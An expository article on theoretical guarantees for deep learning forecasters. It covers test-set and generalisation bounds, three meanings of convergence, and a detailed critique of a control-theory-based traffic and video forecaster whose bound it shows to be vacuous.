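# Theoretical guarantees for deep learning forecasters: generalisation bounds, convergence proofs and theory-guided design

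## What a guarantee for a learned forecaster promises

A forecaster is a model that learns from past data to predict values it has not yet seen. Most of the best forecasters today are deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's errors on past examples are small. Deep networks forecast weather, road traffic, the next frames of a video and the next word of a text.

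Deep learning forecasters work well, but usually nobody has proved beforehand that they would. Liang and Li (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Observer Design for Predictive Learning of High-Dimensional Data*, complain that models for data spread over space and time are "intuitively designed by trial and error", and they want theoretical guarantees most where mistakes are dangerous, as in health care. A guarantee here is a theorem that some error stays below a certain number, or shrinks towards zero, if the data and the model meet certain conditions. How useful the theorem is depends on those conditions and that number, which are easy to overlook when the result is called a "guarantee".

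A network that forecasts city traffic might take the last twelve hours of vehicle counts from road sensors and predict each sensor's count for the next hour. Each forecast gets a loss between 0 and 1, which is the average error as a share of road capacity, capped at 1. A loss of 0.08 means the forecast was off by 8% of capacity on average.

The training error is the average loss over the examples used to set the network's weights. The true error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The city's planner wants to know the true error but can compute only the training error, because the true error is an average over every hour the source could produce. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. In an invented example, a network with a training error of 0.05 and a true error of 0.08 has a gap of 0.03.

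A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the true error or on the gap. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, write it in the usual form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples,

true error ≤ measured error + ε(n, δ).

The last term is the margin, and 1 − δ is the confidence level, so δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. That percentage is easy to misread. It does not mean that 95% of the hourly forecasts will be good, or that next Tuesday's loss will stay under the bound. The true error of a finished network is one fixed number, and the luck lies in the sample that somebody used to measure it. Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, in the lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, describe the user as betting that the one sample in hand is not among the misleading ones. (Coverage guarantees, which concern the interval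 around each single forecast, are a different kind of theorem.)

A bound can also be correct but useless. The traffic loss cannot exceed 1, so a proof that it stays below 1.4 adds nothing. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. For a yes-or-no prediction with two equally common answers, a bound of 50% on the error rate is also vacuous, because random guessing achieves that rate.

### The guarantee that a test set buys

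The simplest guarantee needs only data that played no part in building the network. If we hold back 10,000 cases, train the network on the rest and then freeze it, its average loss on the 10,000 is the test error.

Each test loss is now a random number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is exactly the true error. So the question becomes how far the average of n such numbers can fall below their expected value, which is what Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, settles. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, proves it roughly as follows. Let D be the total shortfall, meaning n times the true error minus the sum of the test losses. For any positive number λ, D reaches nε exactly when e^(λD) reaches e^(λnε). A non-negative random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so the chance in question is at most the mean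 of e^(λD) divided by e^(λnε). Because the test cases are independent, the mean of e^(λD) splits into a product of n factors, one per case, and each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) when the losses lie between 0 and 1. That leaves e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε:

probability that (true error − test error) ≥ ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for ε, and the guarantee is there. With probability at least 1 − δ,

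true error ≤ test error + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is sqrt(ln 20 / 20,000), about 0.012. A traffic network with a test error of 0.080 therefore has a true error of at most 0.092. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the margin only to 0.019, because δ is inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases.

The formula contains no term for the network, so it is the same whether the network has ten weights or ten billion. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) likewise notes that a small error on a held-out validation set guarantees good performance on new data, whatever the model's capacity to memorise. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to change how they report results and use the test set bound.

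For traffic, though, two of the conditions are shaky. The proof used independence at the step where the mean turned into a product, and consecutive hours of traffic are not independent: a jam at eight is usually still there at nine. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the loss were the same for all 24 hours of any given day. Then 10,000 consecutive hours would hold only about 417 separate pieces of evidence, and the honest margin would be 0.06 instead of 0.012. (Theorists repair this with mixing conditions, which require distant parts of a series to be nearly independent.)

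The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases. Seldin's example of a failure is a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to handle Twitter. Opening a new bridge likewise changes the traffic that a city's model has to forecast. Where the order of the data carries information, Seldin suggests keeping it by training on the earlier part and validating on the later part. This tests a forecaster more fairly, but the theorem still applies only if the future resembles the test period.

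A third way to lose the guarantee is to compare networks on the test set and keep the best one. The winner's test error is then no longer an unbiased estimate, because the test set helped to pick the winner. A wider margin restores the guarantee. For a choice among M candidates, the term ln(1/δ) grows to ln(M/δ), for reasons explained next. With 10,000 cases, choosing among 100 networks widens the margin from 0.012 to 0.019, and choosing among a million widens it only to 0.029. *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that M has to count every candidate the search could have reached, including the ones it never visited.

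### Why the training data need more care

The same formula does not work with the training error, even though there is usually far more training data than held-out data. Training adjusts the weights to make the training losses small, so those losses are no longer unbiased estimates of the true error.

Seldin gives an example of how bad this can get. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample contains n of the 2n students, and the model may be any table that maps ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table fits the whole sample, so the training error is zero. At least half the students are not in the sample, and the table can only guess for them, so the true error is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, the test-set formula would have given an upper bound of 0.012.

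The solution is a guarantee that holds simultaneously for every model the training could have picked. If there are M possible models, listed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one separately. The margin can be set so that each model has a probability of at most δ/M that its true error exceeds its training error by more than the margin. The probability that this happens for at least one model is then at most δ, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). The resulting margin, sqrt( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ), is valid for whichever model the training picks. For the birthday tables, M is 2^(2n) and the margin is at least sqrt(ln 2), about 0.83. This is consistent with the true error of 1/4 and close to vacuous, as it should be for a learner that only memorises.

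Nothing forces an equal split of the risk δ. Give each model h a share π(h), with shares that add up to at most 1, and the same argument yields a bound for any countable set of models, including an infinite one. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h at once,

true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + sqrt( ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits this form to Langford and Seeger in 2001. The shares π are called the prior, though they need not express anyone's beliefs. The only strict requirement is that they be fixed before anyone sees the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that the training procedure need not use the prior. A badly chosen prior gives a loose but valid bound.

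One natural prior gives smaller shares to models with longer descriptions. If a model takes b bits to write down in a code fixed in advance, its share is 2^(−b). The shares add up to at most 1, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/π) is b ln 2, which makes the margin easy to calculate.

If the traffic network has 60,000 training examples and one million 32-bit weights, it takes 32 million bits to write down. At 95% confidence the margin is then about 13.6, although the loss cannot exceed 1. A model described in 1,000 bits gets a margin of about 0.076 on the same data. The margin alone reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, or some 5,400 weights at 32 bits each, which is a very small network by current standards.

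The bound is tighter for a model that makes no mistakes on its training data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out this older theorem, from 1987, for predictions that are either right or wrong. A model whose true error rate is above ε gets n independent cases all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Summing over the candidates as before, the true error is at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, with no square root. For 1,000 bits and 60,000 examples, that is 0.012 instead of 0.076. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given error therefore grows in proportion to the length of the model the learner ends up with.

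The bound therefore depends mainly on b, and the number of weights may be a poor measure of b. Wilson argues that large trained networks often compress to a small fraction of their nominal size. If so, a bound based on the compressed size could be far below 13.6.

### Classes too large to list

In theory, weights are real numbers, so the networks they define cannot all be listed. The usual goal for such classes is uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every model in the class at once. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as a number that shrinks to zero as the sample grows and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, exceeds the largest gap between the two errors over the whole class, whatever distribution the data come from. The bound with a prior also covers all models together, but it gives each its own margin,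 whereas uniform convergence gives every model the margin needed for the one with the largest gap. Computing that margin requires a measure of class size that does not rely on counting models.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Attach to each training example a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs. Then average the quality of that match over all possible signs:

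R = average over signs s of [ largest value, over models h, of (1/n) × ( s₁·loss₁(h) + … + sₙ·lossₙ(h) ) ].

For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most 2R + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), a standard result that *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (2023) also uses for deep networks. A class with a single model has R = 0, since random signs cancel on average, and the formula reduces to the test-set bound. If a class can produce any pattern of zeros and ones among its losses, some model always has loss 1 exactly where the sign is plus, so R = 1/2. The bound is then vacuous, because 2R alone equals 1, the largest gap possible.

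The covering number brings back counting by allowing some blur. It is the number of models needed so that every model in the class lies near one of them:

N(ε) = the smallest N for which some h₁, …, h_N leave no model in the class further than ε from all of them,

where the distance between two models is the largest difference between their outputs on any input. The finite-class argument covers the N centres, and a small extra term pays for the step from a model to its nearest centre. What enters the margin is ln N(ε), in the place where ln M stood.

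For networks this logarithm grows with the number of weights. Covering a single weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes 100 points, so covering a million weights takes 100^1,000,000 points. The logarithm of that number is 4.6 million, compared with 60,000 examples. The grid actually has to be finer than this, because a small error in a weight can grow as it passes through the layers. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes how to bound Rademacher complexity by adding up covering numbers at several scales. Improving on 13.6 this way requires assuming something about the weights beyond their number, for example that they are small.

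### Three meanings of convergence

Papers on forecasters also offer "convergence guarantees", and the word covers three unrelated promises.

A training convergence guarantee concerns the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It shows that, on a fixed dataset, the training error falls to a low value as the number of adjustment steps grows. This needs proof because the training error of a deep network is a complicated function of its weights, and there is no obvious reason why small downhill steps should reach its minimum. Low training error does not imply low error on new data, since a lookup table that memorises the training examples also has zero training error.

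Statistical convergence means that as the amount of training data n grows, the trained model's true error approaches the lowest error that any predictor could reach. For traffic, that lowest error is above zero because past sensor readings can't fully predict accidents. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that if training finds the model with the lowest training error, its true error exceeds the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. The first is twice the largest gap between training and true error in the class, and the second is the amount by which the best model in the class falls short of the best possible predictor. More data shrinks the gap. A richer class reduces the shortfall but usually widens the gap, so a proof has to let the class grow slowly enough for both to vanish. Showing that training finds the model with the lowest training error requires a theorem about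 training convergence.

Forecast convergence concerns the passage of time. The network is finished, hours go by, and the state that it predicts approaches the actual state of the system. Liang and Li take the idea from control theory, where an observer is a procedure that reconstructs the hidden state of a running system from its measurements. If z is the hidden state of the traffic at hour k and ẑ is the estimate, they require

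|z − ẑ| → 0 as k → ∞,

from any starting state. The size of the training set does not appear. Neither does a rate: an error that halves every hour satisfies the condition, and so does one that halves every ten years.

A paper can prove any one of these three guarantees without proving the other two. If the abstract mentions only "convergence", readers cannot tell from it which one the paper proves.

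### Four questions for any guarantee

A guarantee may limit a forecaster's true error or only the gap between its training error and its true error, and it may state a limit without giving a number. It may also apply to a different model from the one in use. Bazinet and colleagues point out that many bounds apply only to a modified version of the network, so a planner who runs the original gets no guarantee from them.

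A guarantee depends on its assumptions, commonly that the examples are independent and the loss is bounded. Hourly traffic data fit the independence assumption poorly. It also matters whether an assumption can be checked on real data or concerns something nobody observes, such as the hidden state of the roads.

Some bounds give no number, because the formula contains a constant that nobody can calculate. In a table by Bazinet and colleagues comparing families of bounds, those based on the size of the weights are computable but vacuous for deep networks, while those based on compression are computable and informative but restrict which models qualify. When a bound does give a number, it is fair to compare it with the network's measured error and with the error of a crude rule, such as predicting that the next hour will be like the last one.

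*Generalization in Deep Learning* lists several uses that theory could have, including guaranteeing a model's true error and guiding the search over kinds of model. A held-out test set already does the first easily. An engineer with 10,000 independent held-out cases gets a margin of 0.012, so a theorem with a margin of 0.5 has to be useful in some other way, perhaps by giving a reason to prefer one architecture to another before either is trained.

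## A video and traffic forecaster designed from control theory

Liang and Li use control theory to choose the blocks of their forecaster, the Spatiotemporal Observer, and the order of those blocks. They prove a generalisation bound for the model and the convergence of its forecasts. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the final version in August 2025, with both guarantees still in the abstract.

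Liang and Li criticise the whole field for relying on trial and error. They find too little theory behind both recurrent forecasters for gridded data, which carry a memory from frame to frame, and those that compute all the future frames in one pass. *Linear Dynamics-embedded Neural Networks Design based on State Space Models*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that includes the observer, also says that most methods for such data rely on "empirical heuristics without formal guarantees".

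### How an observer recovers a hidden state

Suppose a car drives at constant speed and a sensor reports its position p every second. Nobody measures the speed v. Keep a running number ξ and update it each second by the rule

new ξ = 0.5 × old ξ + position.

The combination 2p − 4v follows the same rule as ξ. A second later the position is p + v, so the combination becomes 2(p + v) − 4v = 2p − 2v, which is half of 2p − 4v, plus p. Since ξ and the combination both halve and then add the same position each second, the difference between them also halves each second. So ξ approaches 2p − 4v from any starting value.

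A second running number, with 0.75 in place of 0.5, approaches 4p − 16v for the same reason. Subtracting it from twice the first number leaves 8v, and dividing that by 8 gives the speed.

The Luenberger observer does this for linear systems, such as the car. The Kazantzis–Kravaris–Luenberger observer, or KKL observer, extends it to nonlinear ones. Let z be the hidden state, f(z) the state one step later and x = h(z) the measurement. The designer looks for a transformation T that satisfies

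T(f(z)) = A T(z) + B h(z),

where A is a matrix that shrinks every vector and B is another fixed matrix. For the car, T turns (p, v) into (2p − 4v, 4p − 16v), and A contains 0.5 and 0.75. However complicated f is, the transformed state ξ = T(z) moves by scaling and adding, and undoing T at the end gives back z. For n hidden quantities and q measured ones, the usual recipe keeps (n + 1)q running numbers.

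Liang and Li note that a T usually exists for a system with known equations, but people can rarely write it down. For city traffic, even the equations are unknown, so Liang and Li use neural networks to learn T from data.

### From taxi counts to a forecast

One of their datasets, TaxiBJ, divides Beijing into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and records how many taxis enter and leave each cell. The forecaster receives four frames and predicts the next four, which cover two hours, according to *Taylor saves for later* (2021). It works as follows:

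1. It stacks the four input frames into one block, so a single "step" of the model is two hours long.
2. An encoder compresses the block into a smaller representation x. The encoder consists of convolutions, layers that slide a small table of weights across the grid.
3. A network in the role of the inverse of h infers the hidden state z from x.
4. A network in the role of T turns z into ξ.
5. The linear update computes the next ξ as A ∘ ξ + B(x). The sign ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and every entry of A lies between 0 and 1.
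6. Networks in the roles of T's inverse and h turn the new ξ into a predicted z and then a predicted x.
7. A decoder, built like the encoder in reverse, turns the predicted x into four forecast frames.

For longer forecasts the model takes its own output as the next input and repeats the cycle.

Step 5 uses one coefficient per entry of ξ instead of a KKL observer's full matrix A, which would be enormous for a grid. This is valid because the designer of an observer chooses A and can choose a diagonal one. Liang and Li instead justify it by saying that any matrix that shrinks vectors can be made diagonal, which is false in general. A matrix that also rotates vectors cannot be made diagonal, at least with real numbers.

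Training minimises a sum of errors, mainly the squared error between forecast and real frames plus λ0 times their absolute error. Three more terms, weighted by λ1, λ2 and λ3, compare the predicted x, z and ξ with the values the network computes from the real future frames. Liang and Li call these three terms dynamical regularisation. The λ3 term matters most for the theory because it measures how far the learned T is from satisfying the KKL equation.

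### Theorem 1: from covering numbers to a bound

The proof of the generalisation bound closely follows *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin and Zhang, 2019). It first bounds the covering number of a single layer. Suppose the layer has r weights whose squares add up to at most a². Consider a largest possible set of weight settings that are all more than ε apart. Every other setting is within ε of one in the set, since otherwise it could be added, so the set is a cover. Balls of radius ε/2 around the settings in the set do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius a + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that the set has at most (1 + 2a/ε)^r settings, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most r ln(1 + 2a/ε).

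An error made in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each stretches it by at most its spectral norm. The cover of an early layer has to be finer by the product of those norms. The covering numbers of the layers multiply, so their logarithms add. To get a tidy total, Lin and Zhang replace each ln(1 + u) by √u, which is never smaller but can be far larger: for u equal to a million the logarithm is 14 and the square root is 1,000. The result is

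ln N(ε) ≤ ( ‖X‖ K / ε )^(1/2),

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared training inputs and K collects everything about the network.

The observer is not a simple chain of layers, because B carries x around the blocks for z and ξ. Here Liang and Li borrow from He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Why ResNet Works?*, who call the main chain of a network its stem and the side branches its vines. They proved that the covering number of the whole is at most the product of the covering numbers of the parts. Adding up over all scales ε then bounds the Rademacher complexity, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

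true error ≤ training error + 32 n^(−5/8) ( ‖X‖ K / η )^(1/4) + M sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The loss never exceeds M and has Lipschitz constant η, so changing a forecast by some amount changes the loss by at most η times that amount. Lin and Zhang point out that ‖X‖ itself grows like √n, so the middle term shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n despite the power −5/8.

Liang and Li put the constant η in the wrong place in their bound. If the loss is η-Lipschitz, two losses are within ε of each other when the forecasts are within ε/η. Liang and Li instead write ηε, so their bound gets tighter as the loss gets steeper, when it should get looser. They probably kept a formula from Lin and Zhang but changed the meaning of η. In Lin and Zhang, η is a margin and the loss is 2/η-Lipschitz, so dividing by η is correct. Moving η to the numerator of Liang and Li's bound repairs the theorem.

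Like any generalisation bound, the theorem limits only the average error of the observer's one-step predictions, though Liang and Li read it as limiting the error "every time" the observer makes one.

The theorem also requires the n samples to be independent, and the TaxiBJ samples are far from it. Each of the 19,560 training samples covers four hours, two of input and two of forecast. Without overlap they would span almost nine years, but the data run only from 2013 to 2016. The amount of overlap can be estimated from the test set. According to Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PFGNet*, the usual test period is the last four weeks, which contain 1,344 half-hours. Liang and Li have 1,334 test samples. If they use the usual period, each window starts about one frame after the previous one and shares seven of its eight frames with it.

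The loss must also be bounded. Squared error is unbounded unless it is capped, because the decoder's last layer doesn't limit the forecast. The proof covers a slightly simpler network than the one Liang and Li built, because its formula leaves out their skip connections. These pass information directly from the encoder to the decoder, from T to its inverse and from the inverse of h to h.

### Putting numbers into the bound

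Liang and Li do not calculate the value of their bound. The rough calculation below does so for TaxiBJ. Where the paper gives no value for a quantity, the calculation uses one that keeps the bound small or at least modest.

For the stem, K is

2 × (product of the layers' stretch factors) × ( d⁴ × a/s + one term per convolutional layer ) × L².

L is the number of layers, which is 11 with Liang and Li's settings. For the matrix A, a is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and s is its spectral norm. This estimate takes a/s to be 1, its smallest possible value, and sets both η and the product of the stretch factors to 1. It leaves out the convolutional terms and the vine, which could only increase it. The size of ξ, d, is the number of channels times the number of grid cells left after encoding, so with 256 channels it is at least 256.

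For ‖X‖ take 1,000. The training inputs contain about 160 million numbers between 0 and 1, so this corresponds to a typical value of 0.08. Then

K ≈ 2 × 256⁴ × 11² ≈ 1.04 × 10¹²,

32 × 19,560^(−5/8) × (1,000 × 1.04 × 10¹²)^(1/4) ≈ 0.0665 × 5,680 ≈ 380.

The theorem requires a bounded loss. If the loss is capped at 1, the bound is several hundred times the largest possible loss and therefore vacuous, as bounds based on weight sizes usually are for deep networks.

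More realistic choices make the middle term larger. It is proportional to d, so if encoding left a grid of 8 by 8 cells, the term would rise from 380 to about 24,000. If instead each of the ten convolutional layers stretched its input by a factor of 2, it would rise from 380 to about 2,100. More data would shrink the term, but getting it from 380 to below 1 would take about 2.8 billion samples, or 160,000 years of Beijing traffic at one new window every half-hour.

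Part of the excess is avoidable. The d⁴ comes from treating A as a full 256 by 256 matrix, although all but 256 of its weights are zero. Counting only those 256 would turn d⁴ into d² and reduce 380 to 24. But the convolutional terms that the calculation dropped would then be the largest. A single convolution with a 3-by-3 window and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights. It contributes at least the square of that number, which alone gives a middle term of about 280.

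A test set gives a much smaller margin. For a loss with the same cap, 1,334 independent test samples would give a margin of 0.034 at 95% confidence. Even counting only the roughly 167 windows that share no frames, the margin would be about 0.095.

The measured error is even smaller. Liang and Li report a squared error of 0.406 and an absolute error of 15.7 on data scaled between 0 and 1, so these figures must be totals over the 2,048 numbers in a frame. The squared error per number is about 0.0002.

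### Theorem 2: why the state error shrinks

The convergence theorem has a short proof, and it is the argument about the car again. Assume that some T satisfies the KKL equation exactly, so the true transformed state obeys

ξ_k = A ∘ ξ_(k−1) + B(x_(k−1)).

The observer applies the same rule to its estimate, starting from a wrong value. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the term B(x), so each entry of the error is multiplied at every step by its own coefficient in A. After k steps, an entry with coefficient a has been multiplied by a^k, which goes to zero because a is below 1.

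The last step is to get from ξ back to z. The theorem assumes that T never maps two clearly different states to nearly the same ξ, meaning that |z₁ − z₂| ≤ α(|T(z₁) − T(z₂)|) for some function α that goes to zero when its argument does. So when the error in ξ goes to zero, the error in z does too.

How fast an error shrinks depends entirely on A. With a = 0.5, it falls to a thousandth of its original size in ten steps. With a = 0.999, which the theorem also allows, falling to a tenth takes about 2,300 steps, or more than six months at two hours per step.

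The proof assumes that T is exact, but a trained network only approximates it. If the KKL equation is off by up to r at each step, the worst-case error follows e_k = a e_(k−1) + r and settles at r/(1 − a) instead of zero. This limit is 10r for a = 0.9 and 1000r for a = 0.999.

Control theorists who train networks as KKL observers explicitly account for the networks' approximation error. *Learning-based Design of Luenberger Observers for Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2022) treats the error in the learned inverse of T as an unknown disturbance to the estimate, and bounds the estimation error even with bounded sensor noise and bounded errors in the system model. *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025) gives a similar guarantee under approximation errors and uncertainty about the system, but neither paper guarantees that the estimation error goes to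 zero.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) reports that learned observers had no computable error bounds until then, and computes one using software that calculates proven limits on a network's output. That line of work starts from systems with known equations, so engineers can check a learned T against the real dynamics. For traffic, they can check it only against more data. The equation z_k = f(z_(k−1)) also requires a system to evolve by itself, but outside events such as accidents and rainstorms affect traffic.

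The proof also needs a real measurement at every step, because the terms cancel only if the true system and the observer add the same B(x). In a multi-step forecast, the later measurements do not exist yet, so the model uses its own predictions instead. Even with a perfect T, it is then simulating the real system from a slightly wrong starting state. Whether the error shrinks now depends on the system, not on the coefficients in A alone. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow.

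So the theorem concerns one-step forecasts by an observer that keeps receiving data. Liang and Li's Algorithm 1, which summarises how the model forecasts, does not run that observer. An observer carries ξ forward from step to step, and repeated multiplication by A gradually removes the starting error. The algorithm computes a new ξ from the latest group of frames instead of keeping the old one, although another formula in the paper does carry ξ forward. Recomputing ξ assumes that a single group of frames determines the hidden state, and if that were exactly true, no observer would be needed.

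### How much of the accuracy comes from the theory

Liang and Li tested the model on TaxiBJ, Moving MNIST and CIKM. Moving MNIST is synthetic video of two handwritten digits that drift around a frame, and CIKM contains radar maps of rain around Shenzhen. The strongest competitor on TaxiBJ and Moving MNIST is SimVP, a convolutional encoder and decoder with a stack of Inception modules between them. These modules apply windows of several sizes in parallel, and Liang and Li build T, h and their inverses from the same kind of module. On CIKM, the competitor with the lowest absolute error is TrajGRU, a recurrent network.

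| Dataset | Steps per forecast | λ1, λ2, λ3 | Observer | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiBJ (squared error) | 1 | 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Moving MNIST (squared error) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| CIKM (absolute error) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 5.66 | 5.90 |

The observer improves on good baselines by 2% on TaxiBJ, 11% on Moving MNIST and 4% on CIKM. On Moving MNIST, it also uses about a third less memory than SimVP, but about a quarter more computation.

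We can learn little about Theorem 2 from these results, because the theorem describes what happens after many steps, and the model takes only one step on TaxiBJ and Moving MNIST and two on CIKM. In one step, A only rescales the output of one network before another network processes it. The error on TaxiBJ also grows from 0.296 in the first forecast frame to 0.501 in the fourth. This does not contradict the theorem, since all four frames come from the same step, but a reader who had seen only the claim that predictions "gradually converge to the ground truth" would expect the error to shrink.

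The weights λ2 and λ3 are both zero on Moving MNIST and CIKM, so nothing in the training compares the learned T with the KKL equation. The largest gain is on one of these two tests.

Liang and Li also retrained the TaxiBJ model with parts changed. Theorem 2 requires the entries of A to lie between 0 and 1. The error was 0.423 when a smooth function enforced this, 0.428 with no constraint, and 0.432 when A was clipped to the range. Changing how the entries of A are initialised made a bigger difference, lowering the error from 0.421 to 0.406. Measurements enter an observer only through B, but the error without B was 0.419, slightly lower than the 0.423 with B as a 3-by-3 convolution.

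The training loss shows a similar pattern. With squared error alone, the model scored 0.4297 and would have done worse than SimVP. Adding the absolute error on the frames lowered this to 0.4085, and the best choice of the three theory-inspired terms lowered it to 0.4048. Setting all the weights to 1 raised the error to 0.4230. The largest improvement therefore came from the absolute error, which has nothing to do with observers. These differences are small, and Liang and Li give only one number per setting. TaxiBJ has no validation set in their experiments, so they presumably compared the 13 settings on the test data. This seems no different from the trial and error they set out to replace.

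Moving MNIST is the best evidence that the structure itself helps, because the gain there came without the dynamical terms. But the observer's training loss also included the absolute-error term in that test, and Liang and Li ran no version without it on this dataset. Training SimVP with the observer's loss would separate the effect of the structure from that of the absolute-error term.

On CIKM, the observer forecasts the strongest radar echoes, which matter most for flood warnings, less well than TrajGRU. For echoes of at least 40 dBZ, its Heidke skill score, which measures how well a yes-or-no forecast does compared with chance, is 0.159 against TrajGRU's 0.191. Liang and Li explain that the model predicts smooth maps and filters out the sharp areas. Many forecasters have this fault, which Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Video Dynamics with Predictive Differentiable Rendering*,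 attribute to squared error, because a network that is unsure between several futures minimises it by predicting their average. A safety argument for the observer would need to address this problem. Neither theorem does, because one bounds an average loss and the other concerns the hidden state.

### Later scores on the same benchmarks

Comparing the observer with later models on TaxiBJ would require running it again, because its reported error of 0.406 comes from a different set-up. Liang and Li copied their competitors' scores from earlier papers, including 0.414 for SimVP. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) had meanwhile built *OpenSTL*, a common benchmark with shared code for many forecasters. Cai and colleagues, who follow that benchmark, report 0.3282 for SimVP. The same model's error thus differs by about 20% between the two set-ups, ten times the observer's lead over SimVP. One difference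 is the data split. *WaveSFNet* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, has 20,461 training and 500 test samples, while Liang and Li have 19,560 and 1,334.

The error has kept falling within the newer set-up. Cai and colleagues reach 0.2881 with PFGNet, a small convolutional network modelled on how the retina responds to edges, against 0.3108 for an earlier network, TAU. Tang and colleagues cut TAU's error by 9.7% by adding a module that draws each frame as a sum of smooth blobs and replacing squared error with a mix of absolute error and structural similarity.

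Moving MNIST allows a more direct comparison because SimVP scores 23.8 in both the old and new tables. The observer scores 21.2, TAU 19.8 and PFGNet 15.2. *Video Prediction Transformers without Recurrence or Convolution* (2024) reports 12.4 for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. This transformer uses neither the recurrence nor the convolutions of its rivals.

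## Bounds built on weight sizes, and the experiments that tested them

The bound for the Spatiotemporal Observer was hundreds of times larger than the largest possible loss. It is one of a family of bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights. Theorists worked mostly on this family after 2016, when an experiment on image classifiers discredited older bounds that depended only on the class of models.

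### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers once on the real data and once with every training label replaced by a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". They kept the images, architecture and optimiser settings the same. Because random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can learn nothing from them that would help it classify new images.

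On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network with 1.6 million weights got 100% of randomly assigned training labels right. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves. With the real labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network got 95.20% of the random training labels right and 0.11% of the test images.

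Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. The construction places the examples at separate points along a line. Each hidden unit stays at zero up to its own threshold and rises after it. With one threshold just before each point, the outputs can be set one at a time from left to right. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the network above.

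Suppose a bound adds a margin to the training error, and the margin depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples. If the bound holds for any source of data, it holds for images with random labels, where the training error is 0% and the true error is 90%. The margin must therefore be at least 90 percentage points. Because it does not depend on the labels, it is just as large for the real labels. The bound on the true error is then at least 90%, the error rate of guessing, for a network that got 14% of the test images wrong.

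Computing the Rademacher complexity on the actual images does not help, because it is close to its maximum for networks that fit random labels almost perfectly.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels also rule out the idea that training reaches only a simple part of a huge class. If that part were simple, the gap between training error and true error would be small, so the high true error on random labels would come with high training error. But networks can fit random labels with low training error.

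The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain the difference either. The CIFAR-10 network scored 89.05% on the test images when trained with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, only about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, a network trained with a weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still fitted 91% of the random labels.

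The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the weights found by training, because training on real labels could produce different weights from training on random ones.

### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. (Here "margin" has nothing to do with the extra term in a bound.) With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ > 0 at once,

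true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln(W) / (γn) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / n ) ).

The sign Õ hides a constant and some logarithms. ‖X‖, the overall size of the training inputs, is the same as in the Observer's bound, and the term that contains it again shrinks like 1/√n if nothing else changes. W is the largest width of any layer. The trained weights enter through the spectral complexity,

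R = (s₁ × … × s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

written here for layers whose fixed nonlinear step does not itself stretch anything, such as the common one that sets negative numbers to zero.

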